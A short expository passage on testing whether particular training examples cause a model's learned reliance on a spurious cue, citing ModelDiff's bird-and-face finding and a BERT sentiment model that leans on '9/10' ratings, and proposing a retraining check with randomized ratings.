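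If the edits still have the same effect, the suspected examples were not necessary for the reliance. The model may have learned the same association from other examples or from earlier training. In *ModelDiff*, photographs of land birds with human faces in the background strongly influenced predictions only in models that had already been trained on ImageNet, so the reliance on faces depended on both data sets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not retrain their model, BERT, without the film ratings. It had been trained on a great deal of text before their reviews, and may already have associated 9/10 with praise. They could test this by replacing the ratings in the 5,000 training reviews with random numbers, retraining, and checking whether inverting a rating still flips 34% of the predictions.
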